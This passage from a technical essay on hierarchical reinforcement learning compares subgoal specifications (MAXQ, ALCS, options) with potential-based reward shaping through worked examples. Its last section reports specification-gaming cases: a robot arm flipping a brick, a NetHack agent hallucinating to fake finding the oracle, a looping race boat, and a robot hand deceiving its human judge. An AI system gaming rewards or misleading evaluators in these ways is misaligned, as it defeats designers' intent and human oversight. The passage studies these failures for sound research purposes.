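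Han and colleagues let the agent learn the order of the subtasks. Their method, ALCS, receives a set of subtasks and a labelling function that detects when the agent has completed one. The upper level keeps a list of the subtasks completed in the current episode and learns from the task's reward which to attempt next. When they removed the list, the upper level no longer had enough information to choose well.

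Another difficulty arises when an agent completes a subtask by accident. For example, it may walk over the coffee on its way to the office. Because the upper level had chosen the office, ordinary learning credits that choice, and the agent may never learn to choose the coffee. ALCS therefore records the episode as if the upper level had chosen whatever subtask the agent completed. Without this correction, the method performed poorly even on the simple task of bringing coffee to the office.

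### The training schedule

The upper level can estimate a subgoal's value only from the results of the controller's attempts to reach it, and early in training the controller is bad at reaching any subgoal. A designer therefore needs some idea of how long each part takes to learn. Kulkarni and colleagues dealt with this by first training the controller on random subgoals.

In Dietterich's Taxi experiments, all levels learned together, but each subtask had its own exploration schedule. A temperature controlled how random the subtask's choices were. It started at 50 and was multiplied by a fixed factor each time the subtask succeeded, and exploration had practically stopped when it reached 0.1. In the version without simplifications, the factor was 0.9879 for Navigate and 0.9996 for Root, so Navigate stopped exploring after about 510 successes and Root after about 15,500. In the version with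 simplifications, Root stopped after 64 successes, so the same hierarchy needed a very different schedule.

Dietterich tuned these settings until the agent matched or beat the best policy he could write by hand, which is a target that a designer doesn't have if she cannot solve the task herself.

The same kind of schedule failed in Parr's maze because a single very bad attempt could give an action such a low value that the agent never tried it again. Dietterich instead made the agent try every action ten times in each state, and chose the initial values by hand. For leaving an intersection he started at about −40, a seemingly technical setting that relied on his knowledge that the hallway that follows takes about 40 steps in the worst case.

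ALCS needs less of this tuning at the lower level. After every action, the labelling function checks the result against every subtask, and the controller learns from it for all of them. The agent therefore learns something about reaching the coffee even while walking toward the mail, so the designer doesn't have to arrange practice for each subtask.

### The analogy with belief networks

Dietterich expects some readers to be disappointed that MAXQ cannot learn its own hierarchy. He responds by comparing it to belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, with probabilities attached. At first, engineers drew the diagrams and experts supplied the probabilities. Researchers later developed methods to learn the probabilities from data, and then methods to learn the diagrams. He hopes that researchers will similarly "automate most of the work" that MAXQ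 requires of the programmer.

This is a good argument for studying hand-written hierarchies. Before researchers can learn a structure automatically, they need to know what it consists of and what it is good for, and MAXQ specifies both precisely. Until the structure can be learned, though, the programmer has just as much work to do.

The analogy is also weaker when rewards are sparse. Researchers can learn a belief network from existing records, but an agent in Montezuma's Revenge has to collect its own data. Without suitable subgoals, it rarely gets far enough to learn which ones would have helped.

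### Other ways to specify subgoals

The simple form of options that Dietterich discusses divides the work between the designer and the agent differently from MAXQ. The programmer writes a complete policy for each option, and the agent learns only when to use each one. The programmer doesn't have to guess how good the end states are, and she can define an option by an amount of effort, such as walking five steps, which MAXQ does not allow. But she has to solve each subtask herself, which for the key in Montezuma's Revenge would include working out when to jump over the skull.

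Parr and Stuart Russell let the programmer write a partial program that leaves some choices for the agent to learn. In the program for Parr's maze, the top level chooses one of the hallways leading out of the current intersection. Lower routines move the agent forward until it meets a wall and then along the wall to its end, or take one step back and five to the side. The agent learns only which hallway to take, when to use each routine and on which side to go around an obstacle, and the programmer specifies everything else.

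Their learning algorithm finds the best policy that fits the program. It doesn't need values for the end states, because information from later in the task can influence the choices inside every routine. But if a routine's best choice depends on the final goal, its policy must depend on that goal too, so the agent cannot simply reuse the routine for other goals. Dietterich gave up the guarantee of the best overall policy so that subtasks would work in any context.

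When Dietterich rebuilt Parr's maze program in MAXQ, he needed several programming tricks and had to specify the goal conditions much more carefully. His version learned about ten times faster than Q-learning, but it stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for Q-learning and the 4,300 Parr reported for his own method.

A policy sketch requires much less writing. For each task, the designer lists the subtask names in order, such as "get wood, use toolshed", with no completion test or reward for the individual steps. The agent has to learn what "get wood" means from what the tasks containing it have in common. A single task would not provide enough information for this, so the designer has to supply many related tasks whose lists share names.

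| Specification | What a person supplies | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Options with given policies | the menu, when each option starts and stops, and how it acts | which option to use |
| Partial program | a program with some choices left open | the open choices |
| MAXQ | termination predicates, permitted actions, pseudo-rewards | a policy for every subtask |
| Reward machine | detectors for events, and the order in which events lead to reward | how to act at each stage |
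| Policy sketch | an ordered list of names for each of many tasks | what each name means and when to stop |
| ALCS | detectors for completed subtasks | how to complete them, and in what order |

Han and colleagues tested ALCS on eight tasks against other methods, five of which received the same subtasks and labelling function. ALCS learned faster than all of them on every task except bringing coffee to the office, where a method that infers a reward machine did better. On the four-package task, all the other methods failed. Since ALCS and those five methods had the same subtasks and labelling function, the differences between them came from how they learned. This is evidence against crediting the results entirely to the person who divided up the task.

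Han and colleagues describe the information they supply as minimal, and it is in the sense that nobody has to state the order of the subgoals. The labelling function is also easy to write in their small grid worlds, because the program already stores which square the agent is on and which square has the coffee. In other environments, writing a function that reports completion can take a great deal of work.

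### Eight milestones in Montezuma's Revenge

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, show how much a completion test can contain. In their system, one language model writes a program that simulates the game, and another uses the simulation to preview the result of each action before choosing one. To measure progress, Dong and colleagues divided the route into eight milestones. Each has its own test, a Python function that reads the positions of objects from an existing tool:

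| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Reach the foot of the ladder | the explorer's lower edge is within 8 pixels of the base of the first ladder |
| Climb the ladder | the explorer's height passes the ladder's midpoint |
| Cross the rope | the explorer touches the rope and moves at least 16 pixels sideways while in contact |
| Descend to the key room | the explorer enters a fixed rectangle on the screen |
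| Obtain the key | the key disappears and the number of items held goes up |
| Return to the door | the explorer overlaps the door |
| Unlock the door | the number of items held goes down and the door-open flag is on |
| Leave the room | the explorer leaves the screen through the designated exit |

Just to write the rope test, the designer had to know that the rope matters, that touching it is not the same as crossing it, that crossing means moving sideways, and that 16 pixels is far enough. The test for unlocking the door uses the number of items to distinguish opening the door from standing next to it, which hierarchical DQN's test did not do. Dong and colleagues found the rectangle for the key room by experiment.

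The explorer must also complete the milestones in the listed order and gets no credit for completing one early, so their exact wording matters. Suppose the list puts the foot of the first ladder before its midpoint. If that ladder is the one below the starting platform, the explorer climbs down past the midpoint before reaching the foot. Depending on how the function for the midpoint treats direction, the explorer may then get credit for the midpoint immediately at the foot or have to climb back up needlessly.

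These tests determine where the system saves its progress and are not used to reward a learning agent. When the explorer passes a milestone in the real game, the system saves the state and returns to it if the explorer dies or makes no progress for 12 steps. The planner also receives the number of milestones passed so far.

The saved states may matter more to the explorer's progress than the simulation does. With the language model Qwen3-Coder as planner, the explorer passed five milestones whether the previews came from Mind-Studio or from an older method, PoE-World. Yet Mind-Studio's previews correctly predicted the explorer's exact position after the chosen action 49% of the time, and PoE-World's almost never did. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the explorer passed all eight with either method. The planners may have known the game already, or the saved states may have made up for bad previews.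 Dong and colleagues did not test the system without the milestones, so their results do not show whether the saved states made the difference.

### Where the work goes

In the Taxi problem, the three numbers of the original reward specify the task completely, and Q-learning can solve it from them. Everything the programmer adds for the hierarchy speeds up learning, and in a task with very sparse rewards it may be necessary for the agent to learn anything, but it does not make the task easier to specify.

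The other formats mostly replace one kind of work with another. A programmer who writes options doesn't need to estimate how good the end states are, but has to write the policies. Policy sketches need no completion tests, but they require many related tasks. ALCS comes closer to a real saving, because the agent learns the order from the task's reward and the only added requirement is training time. Reuse also saves work, since a programmer who has defined Navigate can use it in Get, Put and Refuel, and in any later subtask that involves driving to a known place.

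Choosing which subgoals to include is the only decision that none of these formats leaves to the agent. Whether a programmer writes a policy for fetching the key, a test for having it, or only the word "key" in a list, someone has already decided that the key is worth fetching.

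## Subgoal rewards and shaping rewards compared

A designer who has decided that the ladders and the key are worth reaching can use that knowledge to shape the reward or make them subgoals for the agent to choose from. The two methods can mislead the agent in different ways.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its optimal policies. Their method uses a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one to states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task's reward plus

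$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back down.

Over a whole episode, these gains and losses cancel. Suppose the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. With the usual discounting, the added rewards sum to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$

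Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks toward zero and the first term disappears, provided the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to make it disappear by setting the potential of every final state to zero. The return with shaping is then

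$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot change the potential of its starting state, so shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the same result for action values, with $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ under any policy. A policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is therefore nearly optimal in the original one.

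Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks. They trace some well-known shaping bugs to such rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse to designers with certain kinds of partial knowledge about how actions change the state. Even for them, no added reward without this form is safe in general. An ordinary bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know that task well enough to check.

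The guarantee covers only the optimal policy. How fast the agent finds it is a separate matter, and a proof by Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows why. Compare a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping reward with one that doesn't, but whose initial action values are higher by $\Phi(s)$. The first agent corrects its estimate by an amount proportional to

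$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The second agent's action values already include the two potentials, so its correction is the same as the first agent's. After the same experiences, the two agents' values still differ only by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state, so they choose actions with the same probabilities.

A potential is therefore a set of initial guesses about how good each state is. Sutton and Barto's textbook recommends using initial values to give the agent advice on how to reach a goal, but bad guesses slow learning. Wiewiora points out that an agent whose initial values are too low may need exponential time to find the goal even once, whereas optimistic values keep the time polynomial in tasks without randomness.

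### Potentials built from subgoals

To turn subgoals into a potential, Ng and colleagues used a grid world in which the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The state includes the flags picked up so far. Klassen gives the formula:

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here $n$ is the number of subgoals the agent has completed, and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so a state's true value is minus the number of steps left. The formula assumes that the five stages are equally long. The 0.5 is presumably there because the agent is, on average, halfway to the next flag.

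With a made-up estimate of 40 steps, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, reaching −4 after the fourth. The agent therefore gets 8 for each flag and another 4 at the goal, where the potential is zero, for a total of 36 whatever route it takes. These rewards look like ordinary bonuses for flags, and they are harmless in this task because the agent can pick up each flag only once and must pick up all of them to finish.

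The designer supplies the order of the flags and a rough estimate of the distance. A more finely tuned estimate could work better, and Ng and colleagues tried one. The ideal potential would be the optimal value function. The shaped value of every state would then be zero, and the agent could tell a good action from a bad one by its immediate reward. Dietterich's ideal pseudo-rewards are also the optimal values of the end states. Perfect advice in both methods therefore requires knowing the solution, so the practical question is how much rough advice helps.

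### An experiment with people's subgoals

In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked ten people without expertise in subgoals, half of them computer science students, to choose subgoals for two tasks. Each participant marked two subgoals on a picture of a grid with four connected rooms, and two on a pinball table where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. They tended to choose the hallways in the rooms, and gaps and branching points on the pinball table.

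Five other participants watched a video of a robot arm's failed attempts to pick up a box and place it somewhere, then wrote down how they would teach the task to a child. All five gave the same two subgoals: move the arm to where it can grasp the box, then grasp it.

The potential was

$$\Phi(h) = \eta\, c(h),$$

where $h$ is the history of states in the episode, $c(h)$ is the number of subgoals the agent has reached in order, and $\eta$ is a weight. The potential goes up by $\eta$ at each subgoal and stays up. The telescoping argument still works because the potential depends only on what has happened so far.

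Okudo and Yamada compared this with random subgoals, no subgoals, and a "naive" version in which only the subgoal state has a positive potential. The naive version rewards the agent for reaching the subgoal and penalizes it for leaving.

| Average time to reach a target | Participants' subgoals | Random subgoals | No subgoals | Naive potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes until the agent needs under 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
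| Pinball: episodes until the agent needs under 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm: epochs until 60% of attempts succeed | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

The participants' subgoals did best in every row, but the statistical tests support a weaker conclusion. In the four rooms, the only significant result was that the naive potential did worse than everything else. Its results varied so widely (a standard deviation of 444 episodes, against 18 or less for the others) that the test may have failed to detect a real difference between having subgoals and having none. In pinball, the participants' subgoals and random ones both did significantly better than the plain algorithm for the easier targets, but did not differ significantly from each other. For the robot arm, the participants' subgoals were significantly better than random ones only at the 60% target, and never significantly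 better than the plain algorithm.

Random subgoals worked surprisingly well on the two navigation tasks. Okudo and Yamada suggest that this is because many random places lie on an optimal route. They estimate that about 65% do in the four rooms and 20% in pinball, but none do for the robot arm. This explanation seems right, and it suggests that people's subgoals help most when useful intermediate states are rare. The evidence is weak, though, because each method had only ten runs on the robot arm.

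The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy does not ensure fast learning. At the end of training in the four rooms, agents with the naive potential still needed 552 steps on average, compared with 19 for agents with the participants' subgoals, even though the optimal policy was the same for both. Wiewiora's equivalence probably explains the difference. The naive potential acts like an initial value estimate that rates the subgoal state above all its neighbours, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the agent needs about 70 updates per action to halve that error.

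The weight $\eta$ also mattered. The best value in both navigation tasks was 0.01, a hundredth of the goal's reward. In the four rooms, setting $\eta = 1$, equal to the goal's reward, made learning worse. A rough calculation suggests why. With a discount rate of 0.99 and a route of 19 steps, a state's value rises from about 0.83 at the start to 1 just before the goal, so each third of the route should add roughly 0.055. By this estimate, a weight of 0.01 is somewhat low and 1 is about 18 times too high. The designer still has to estimate a subgoal's value, although a poor estimate now only wastes training time.

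As printed, the algorithm also doesn't return the potential to zero at the goal, as the condition on final states requires, so an agent that reached both subgoals keeps a little extra reward. In the four rooms the extra is about 2% of the goal's reward, enough to justify a detour of less than two steps. It probably made no difference there, but it could with a larger weight.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping rewards. But the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to scaling, so a designer would have somewhat less tuning to do.

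Some advice, such as "moving right or down is usually good", is hard to write as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from such advice during training, and claimed that this left the optimal policy unchanged if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this claim is false. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it can shift the values of different actions by different amounts, and the agent can settle on a worse policy. Adding the missing correction preserved the optimal policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning. They recommend steering the agent's choices toward the advice at first and gradually reducing this influence to zero.

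### One checkpoint under four arrangements

This small example compares shaping with hierarchy in a task whose only positive reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The designer considers a checkpoint along the way useful. The discount rate is $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward counts in full on the first move, 0.9 times as much on the second, 0.81 times as much on the third, and so on.

Suppose first that a single-level agent earns a bonus $b$ every time it enters the checkpoint. It can step out and back in with two moves, and the goal is three moves past the checkpoint. Counting from the moment it enters, an agent that loops forever earns

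$$b\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = \frac{b}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26\,b,$$

while an agent that continues to the goal earns $b + 0.9^3 = b + 0.729$. Looping is better as soon as $b$ exceeds 0.171. A bonus of a fifth of the goal's reward may seem modest, but it is enough to keep the agent from ever going to the goal. More patient agents are easier to distract, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit falls to about 0.02.

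The obvious fix is to give the bonus only once. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) note that many practical tasks rely on rewards of this kind, for subgoals the agent can visit only once per episode. The agent can no longer gain by looping, but it may still take a detour to collect the bonus. Suppose a direct route reaches the goal on move 4 and returns 0.729, while a detour passes the checkpoint on move 2, reaches the goal on move 6 and returns $0.9b + 0.590$. The detour is better once $b$ exceeds 0.154. The designer must therefore know the length of both routes to choose a safe bonus.

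The designer doesn't need to know this if she uses a potential. She can give the checkpoint a potential of $p$ and every other state a potential of zero. An agent that takes the detour gains $0.9p$ when it enters the checkpoint on move 2, or $0.81p$ after discounting. It loses $p$ when it leaves on move 3, which is also $0.81p$ after discounting. These cancel, so the detour is worth 0.590 for any $p$, and the direct route is still worth more. The shaping rewards from looping also sum to zero.

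If the potential stays high after the checkpoint, as in Okudo and Yamada's study, the agent loses the gain over several moves. It again gains $0.81p$ on move 2. It then loses $0.1p$ on each of moves 3, 4 and 5, because the discounted potential of the next state is slightly lower than the current one, and loses $p$ on reaching the goal. After discounting, the losses come to $0.22p + 0.59p = 0.81p$.

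The shaping reward has to subtract the potential whenever an episode ends, including when the agent fails. Suppose an enemy kills the agent at the checkpoint on move 2, and the program ends the episode without subtracting it. The agent keeps $0.81p$, so if $p$ is greater than 0.9, dying at the checkpoint gives a higher return than walking to the goal.

In a hierarchy, the checkpoint is a subgoal, and the controller receives an intrinsic reward of 1 for reaching it. The meta-controller learns only from the task's reward. If it keeps choosing the checkpoint, the controller collects an intrinsic reward each time, but the meta-controller receives nothing and delays reaching the goal. If the checkpoint and the goal are both available as subgoals and the controller can reach both, the meta-controller learns a value of 0.729 for heading directly to the goal and 0.590 for stopping at the checkpoint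 first, so it prefers the direct route. The size of the intrinsic reward does not affect this comparison.

The controller may behave badly on the way to the subgoal. Suppose the subgoal is a checkpoint that can be reached by two paths, and the task gives a penalty of 0.5 for taking the shorter one. The goal is three moves past the checkpoint.

| | Short path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.5 on move 2 | none |
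| Reaches the checkpoint | move 3 | move 5 |
| Controller's return | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| Reaches the goal | move 6 | move 8 |
| Return from the task | 0.590 − 0.45 = 0.140 | 0.478 |

The controller learns the short path because the penalty is not part of its reward, and the agent loses more than two thirds of the return it could have had. Rescaling the intrinsic reward doesn't help, since multiplying it by 10 or by 0.01 changes the controller's return on both paths by the same factor, and the short path still has the higher return.

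A single-level agent with the same reward of 1 for reaching the checkpoint would correctly choose the safe path, because it counts the penalty and the bonus in the same total, which is 0.950 on the short path and 1.134 on the safe one. It would switch to the short path only if the bonus were greater than about 2.2. In this respect, separating the rewards makes the agent worse than plain reward shaping would.

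The meta-controller's reward includes the penalty, but it can only choose a subgoal, not the route the controller takes to reach it. The designer could fix this by adding a waypoint on the safe path to the menu, which the meta-controller could then choose first. But she would have to notice the penalty herself to know that the waypoint was needed.

Hierarchical DQN has this separation. Its printed update also discounts once per subgoal rather than once per move, although Kulkarni and colleagues state a fully discounted sum as the meta-controller's objective. With the goal as the next subgoal, the update would value the short path at $-0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4$ and the safe path at 0.9, whereas their fully discounted values are 0.140 and 0.478. Both calculations favor the safe path here. But if the safe path took 50 moves, the update would still value it at 0.9, although its fully discounted return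 would be close to zero and the short path would be the better choice.

### MAXQ's two completion functions

In MAXQ, the subtask's policy does take the penalty into account. Dietterich trains each subtask on the sum of the task's own reward and the pseudo-reward for the way the subtask ends. If reaching the checkpoint has a pseudo-reward of $p$, the short path is worth $0.81p - 0.45$ to the subtask and the safe path $0.656p$. The subtask learns the safe path as long as $p$ is below about 2.92. (MAXQ's printed algorithm discounts the pseudo-reward by one more step, which moves the limit to 3.25.)

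The pseudo-reward can also be too small. If it is zero, an agent that never reaches the checkpoint does as well as one that takes the safe path. Dietterich's taxi avoids this problem because every move earns −1, which gives the agent an incentive to finish the subtask. In a task with sparse rewards, the pseudo-reward has to provide that incentive. If every path began with an unavoidable penalty of 0.1 on the first move, a pseudo-reward below about 0.15 would make doing nothing the best policy for the subtask, even though taking the safe path to the goal would still be worth 0.378. The designer has to choose a number between 0.15 and 2.92, much as she has to choose a suitable weight for a shaping reward.

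Training the subtask on both kinds of reward creates another difficulty. The parent, the subtask one level up, has to estimate how much task reward calling this subtask will bring. If the subtask's values include the pseudo-reward, the parent's estimates will too. Dietterich writes that the pseudo-rewards then "contaminate" the values throughout the hierarchy.

To prevent this, he uses the way MAXQ splits an action's value. Within subtask $i$, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

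$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

$V(a,s)$ is the task reward the agent expects while $a$, which may be a subtask, is running. The completion function $C(i,s,a)$ is the discounted reward it expects from the end of $a$ until subtask $i$ ends. In the taxi trip worth 10, $V$ is −2 for fetching the passenger and $C$ is 12 for the rest of the trip.

Each subtask learns two completion functions. The inner one, $\tilde{C}$, includes the pseudo-reward, and the subtask uses it to choose its actions. The outer one, $C$, leaves the pseudo-reward out, and the parent uses it to calculate what the subtask is worth. Suppose action $a$ takes $N$ steps and ends in state $s'$. The algorithm first finds the best next action according to the inner function:

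$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'}\big[\tilde{C}(i,s',a') + V(a',s')\big]$$

It then moves each completion function a little toward its own target:

$$\tilde{C}(i,s,a) \;\leftarrow\; \gamma^N\big[\tilde{R}_i(s') + \tilde{C}(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\big]$$

$$C(i,s,a) \;\leftarrow\; \gamma^N\big[C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\big]$$

Both targets use the same action $a^*$, even when the outer function gives another action a higher value. The inner function determines how the subtask behaves, and the outer function measures how much task reward that behaviour yields.

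Suppose the pseudo-reward is 4, which is too high. Inside the subtask, the short path is worth $3.24 - 0.45 = 2.79$ and the safe path 2.62, so the subtask learns the short one. The outer function leaves out the 3.24 and records −0.45 for reaching the checkpoint. The parent adds the value of continuing to the goal and correctly values the whole plan at 0.140. If another route to the goal were worth 0.729, the parent would take it. If the pseudo-reward contaminated its values, the parent would instead estimate the plan through the checkpoint at 3.38 and choose that.

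The two functions keep the parent's estimates accurate but do not correct the subtask's behaviour. Dietterich proves that, under standard conditions on learning rates and exploration, the algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which every subtask is optimal for its own combined reward. With a pseudo-reward of 4, that policy takes the short path.

A designer who is unsure what pseudo-reward to use can define several copies of the subtask that differ only in that number, and the agent can learn which copy to use in the parent task. With pseudo-rewards of 1 and 4, the agent would learn that the first copy leads to a return of 0.478 and the second to 0.140, and it would use the first. This works only because the outer values exclude the pseudo-rewards. The agent needs more training because it has to learn every copy, and at least one of the designer's guesses has to be good enough.

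The designer can also combine the methods. Okudo and Yamada say that Gao and colleagues had already shown that potential-based shaping leaves the policies unchanged in MAXQ too, but consider it laborious to design a potential for every level.

### The effects of separating the rewards

If only the controller receives the subgoal reward, looping or taking a detour to collect it cannot increase the meta-controller's return, however large the reward is. This solves the problem that most worried critics of shaping. A plain bonus doesn't solve it. Potential-based shaping does, for any weight, but the designer has to express her knowledge as a function of the state and handle the end of each episode correctly.

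Badly defined subtasks can still cause loops. In Dietterich's two-room maze, the agent went back and forth because the parent task had nothing else to choose, even though no top-level reward favoured doing so. The separation also doesn't stop the agent from passing a completion test without achieving what the designer intended. The controller still earns its full reward for passing, just as a single-level agent would earn its bonus.

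The separation introduces a further distortion when the controller receives only the subgoal reward, as in hierarchical DQN. The controller then ignores any penalty that doesn't keep it from reaching the subgoal. MAXQ mostly avoids this, but it requires the designer to set a number within the right range.

The menu adds another distortion because a bad one can rule out the best route, regardless of the size of any reward. Suppose the designer requires the agent to pass the checkpoint before heading for the goal. In the detour example, the agent then earns 0.590 instead of 0.729, a loss of 19%. A bad shaping reward makes the wrong route more attractive but leaves the right one available. In this example, a one-time bonus of 0.1 at the same checkpoint would have left the direct route optimal.

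The designer can remove this restriction by offering the upper level every primitive action alongside the subgoals. Dietterich cites a proof by Sutton, Precup and Singh that, with a fixed set of options, learning then converges to the optimal policy. But he adds that it is hard to say formally how much the options still speed up learning, and that they may even slow it down. Potential-based shaping has the same limitation, since its guarantee covers the policy the agent eventually learns but not how long learning takes.

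## Recorded cases of subgoals acting as proxies

A proxy is a measurable target that a designer uses instead of what she wants, such as a brick's height instead of a firm grip on the brick. Every subgoal reward relies on a proxy, since the program can only reward what its completion test measures. Researchers have recorded agents passing the test without reaching the subgoal, collecting the reward repeatedly instead of moving on, reaching the subgoal in a state that makes the next step impossible, and causing undesirable effects that the reward doesn't account for.

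### Passing the test without reaching the subgoal

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward for stacking alone, the agent learned nothing, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then stack it. They therefore added rewards for earlier stages:

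| Stage | Test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | the point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | the bricks are stacked | 1 |

The agent evidently receives these rewards at every time step, since a successful one collects more than 100 in an episode of 150 steps.

The grasp test checks the brick's height and ignores the gripper, because Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could only reach the required height if the arm was holding it. But one version of the reward they tried during design measured the brick's position at the wrong point, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which flipping raises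 even though the arm isn't holding anything.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as one for stacking, while Popov and colleagues, who ran the experiment, call it a grasping reward. Measuring a better point on the brick would be enough to stop the flip. For a full stacking test, Krakovna and colleagues would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They note that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

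A more elaborate case comes from NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each play. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, asked a language model which of two game messages, such as "The door opens.", described the better event. They trained a reward function on its answers and added this message reward to the task's own reward, with a weight on each:

$$r = \alpha_1 r_{\text{message}} + \alpha_2 r_{\text{task}}$$

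The messages work much like a long list of subgoals. The program gives a smaller reward each time a message reappears in an episode, to keep the agent from opening the same door repeatedly.

In one task, the agent earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The Motif agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, yet it almost never went past the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The completion test checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so the agent received the reward.

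Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that produce acceptable behaviour separately can produce unwanted behaviour together. They point out that an agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick. But that agent did not learn to find the real oracle either, so it may have lacked the skill to survive long enough. The loophole was in the task's own test, and the message reward made the agent capable enough to reach it. This fits a warning by Krakovna and colleagues that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses.

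Counting success only when the agent was not hallucinating closed the loophole, and the agent still did well, though it succeeded less often. Klissarov and colleagues also found that giving the language model reworded instructions with almost the same meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon to look for the oracle. This worked without fixing the test, but a designer could hardly have known in advance which wording would work.

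### Collecting the reward instead of moving on

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

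Krakovna and colleagues give this as an example of badly designed reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the shaping rewards around a loop cancel out, whereas these targets gave reward again on every lap. However, OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing, so the targets seem to have replaced the task reward instead of supplementing it. Rewarding each target only once would have stopped the circling, but the agent would still have had no reason to cross the finish line after the last target.

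OpenAI suggests three other remedies: learning from human demonstrations, asking people to judge the agent's behaviour, and inferring the purpose of a race from many similar games. The article reports no test of them on the boat. Human judgment can also fail. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so the person judging it thought it had grasped the object.

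The Lego arm also sometimes kept holding its brick instead of stacking it. According to Popov and colleagues, letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published values, though, stacking is still the better choice. If 100 steps remain, holding the brick earns 25 in total. Letting go and earning the stacking reward after a gap of $g$ steps earns $100 - g$, which is more if $g$ is less than 75. If the failed version used similar values, the agent had learned that letting go reduced its reward but had not yet discovered what stacking was worth. The CoastRunners agent, by contrast, did score more by circling than it could have by finishing.

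Popov and colleagues added a reward that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches its place on top of the other brick, to guide the arm toward stacking. They also rewarded the arm for moving closer to the brick it had to pick up. The agent learned the whole task with these additions, whereas it had never got beyond grasping with rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking alone.

*Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a later study of robotic stacking, gives the robot the reward for the highest stage it has reached plus a fixed amount for each lower stage, so it keeps credit for earlier stages as it advances. The stacking test depends only on the positions of the two objects, so the robot can start receiving the stacking reward before it lets go of the object it is holding.

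### Reaching the subgoal in the wrong state

In a third failure, the Lego arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. The grasp test measured only height, so any grip that lifted the brick passed. Popov and colleagues stress that stacking depends critically on picking up the brick "in a sensible way". A designer could write a stricter test only if she knew which grips allow stacking.

They also changed where episodes start. In one version, some episodes began with the brick already in the gripper. This helped when the agent received all the stage rewards, but it still learned nothing from the stacking reward alone. In another version, a controller that had already learned the task acted for a random number of steps before the learning agent took over. The stacking reward alone was then enough, and the agent learned the task in every run within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour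 on 16 robots.

Without stage rewards, the agent gains nothing by flipping the brick or holding on to it. But this method needs a person or controller that can already perform at least part of the task, and Popov and colleagues presumably trained the controller with their stage rewards. If so, the designer's knowledge of the stages still entered the training through the starting states.

### Costs the reward leaves out

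The agent in CoastRunners evidently lost too little reward from the fire and collisions to outweigh the points it gained. A case from 2026 shows more clearly how designers can discover a missing penalty and then another.

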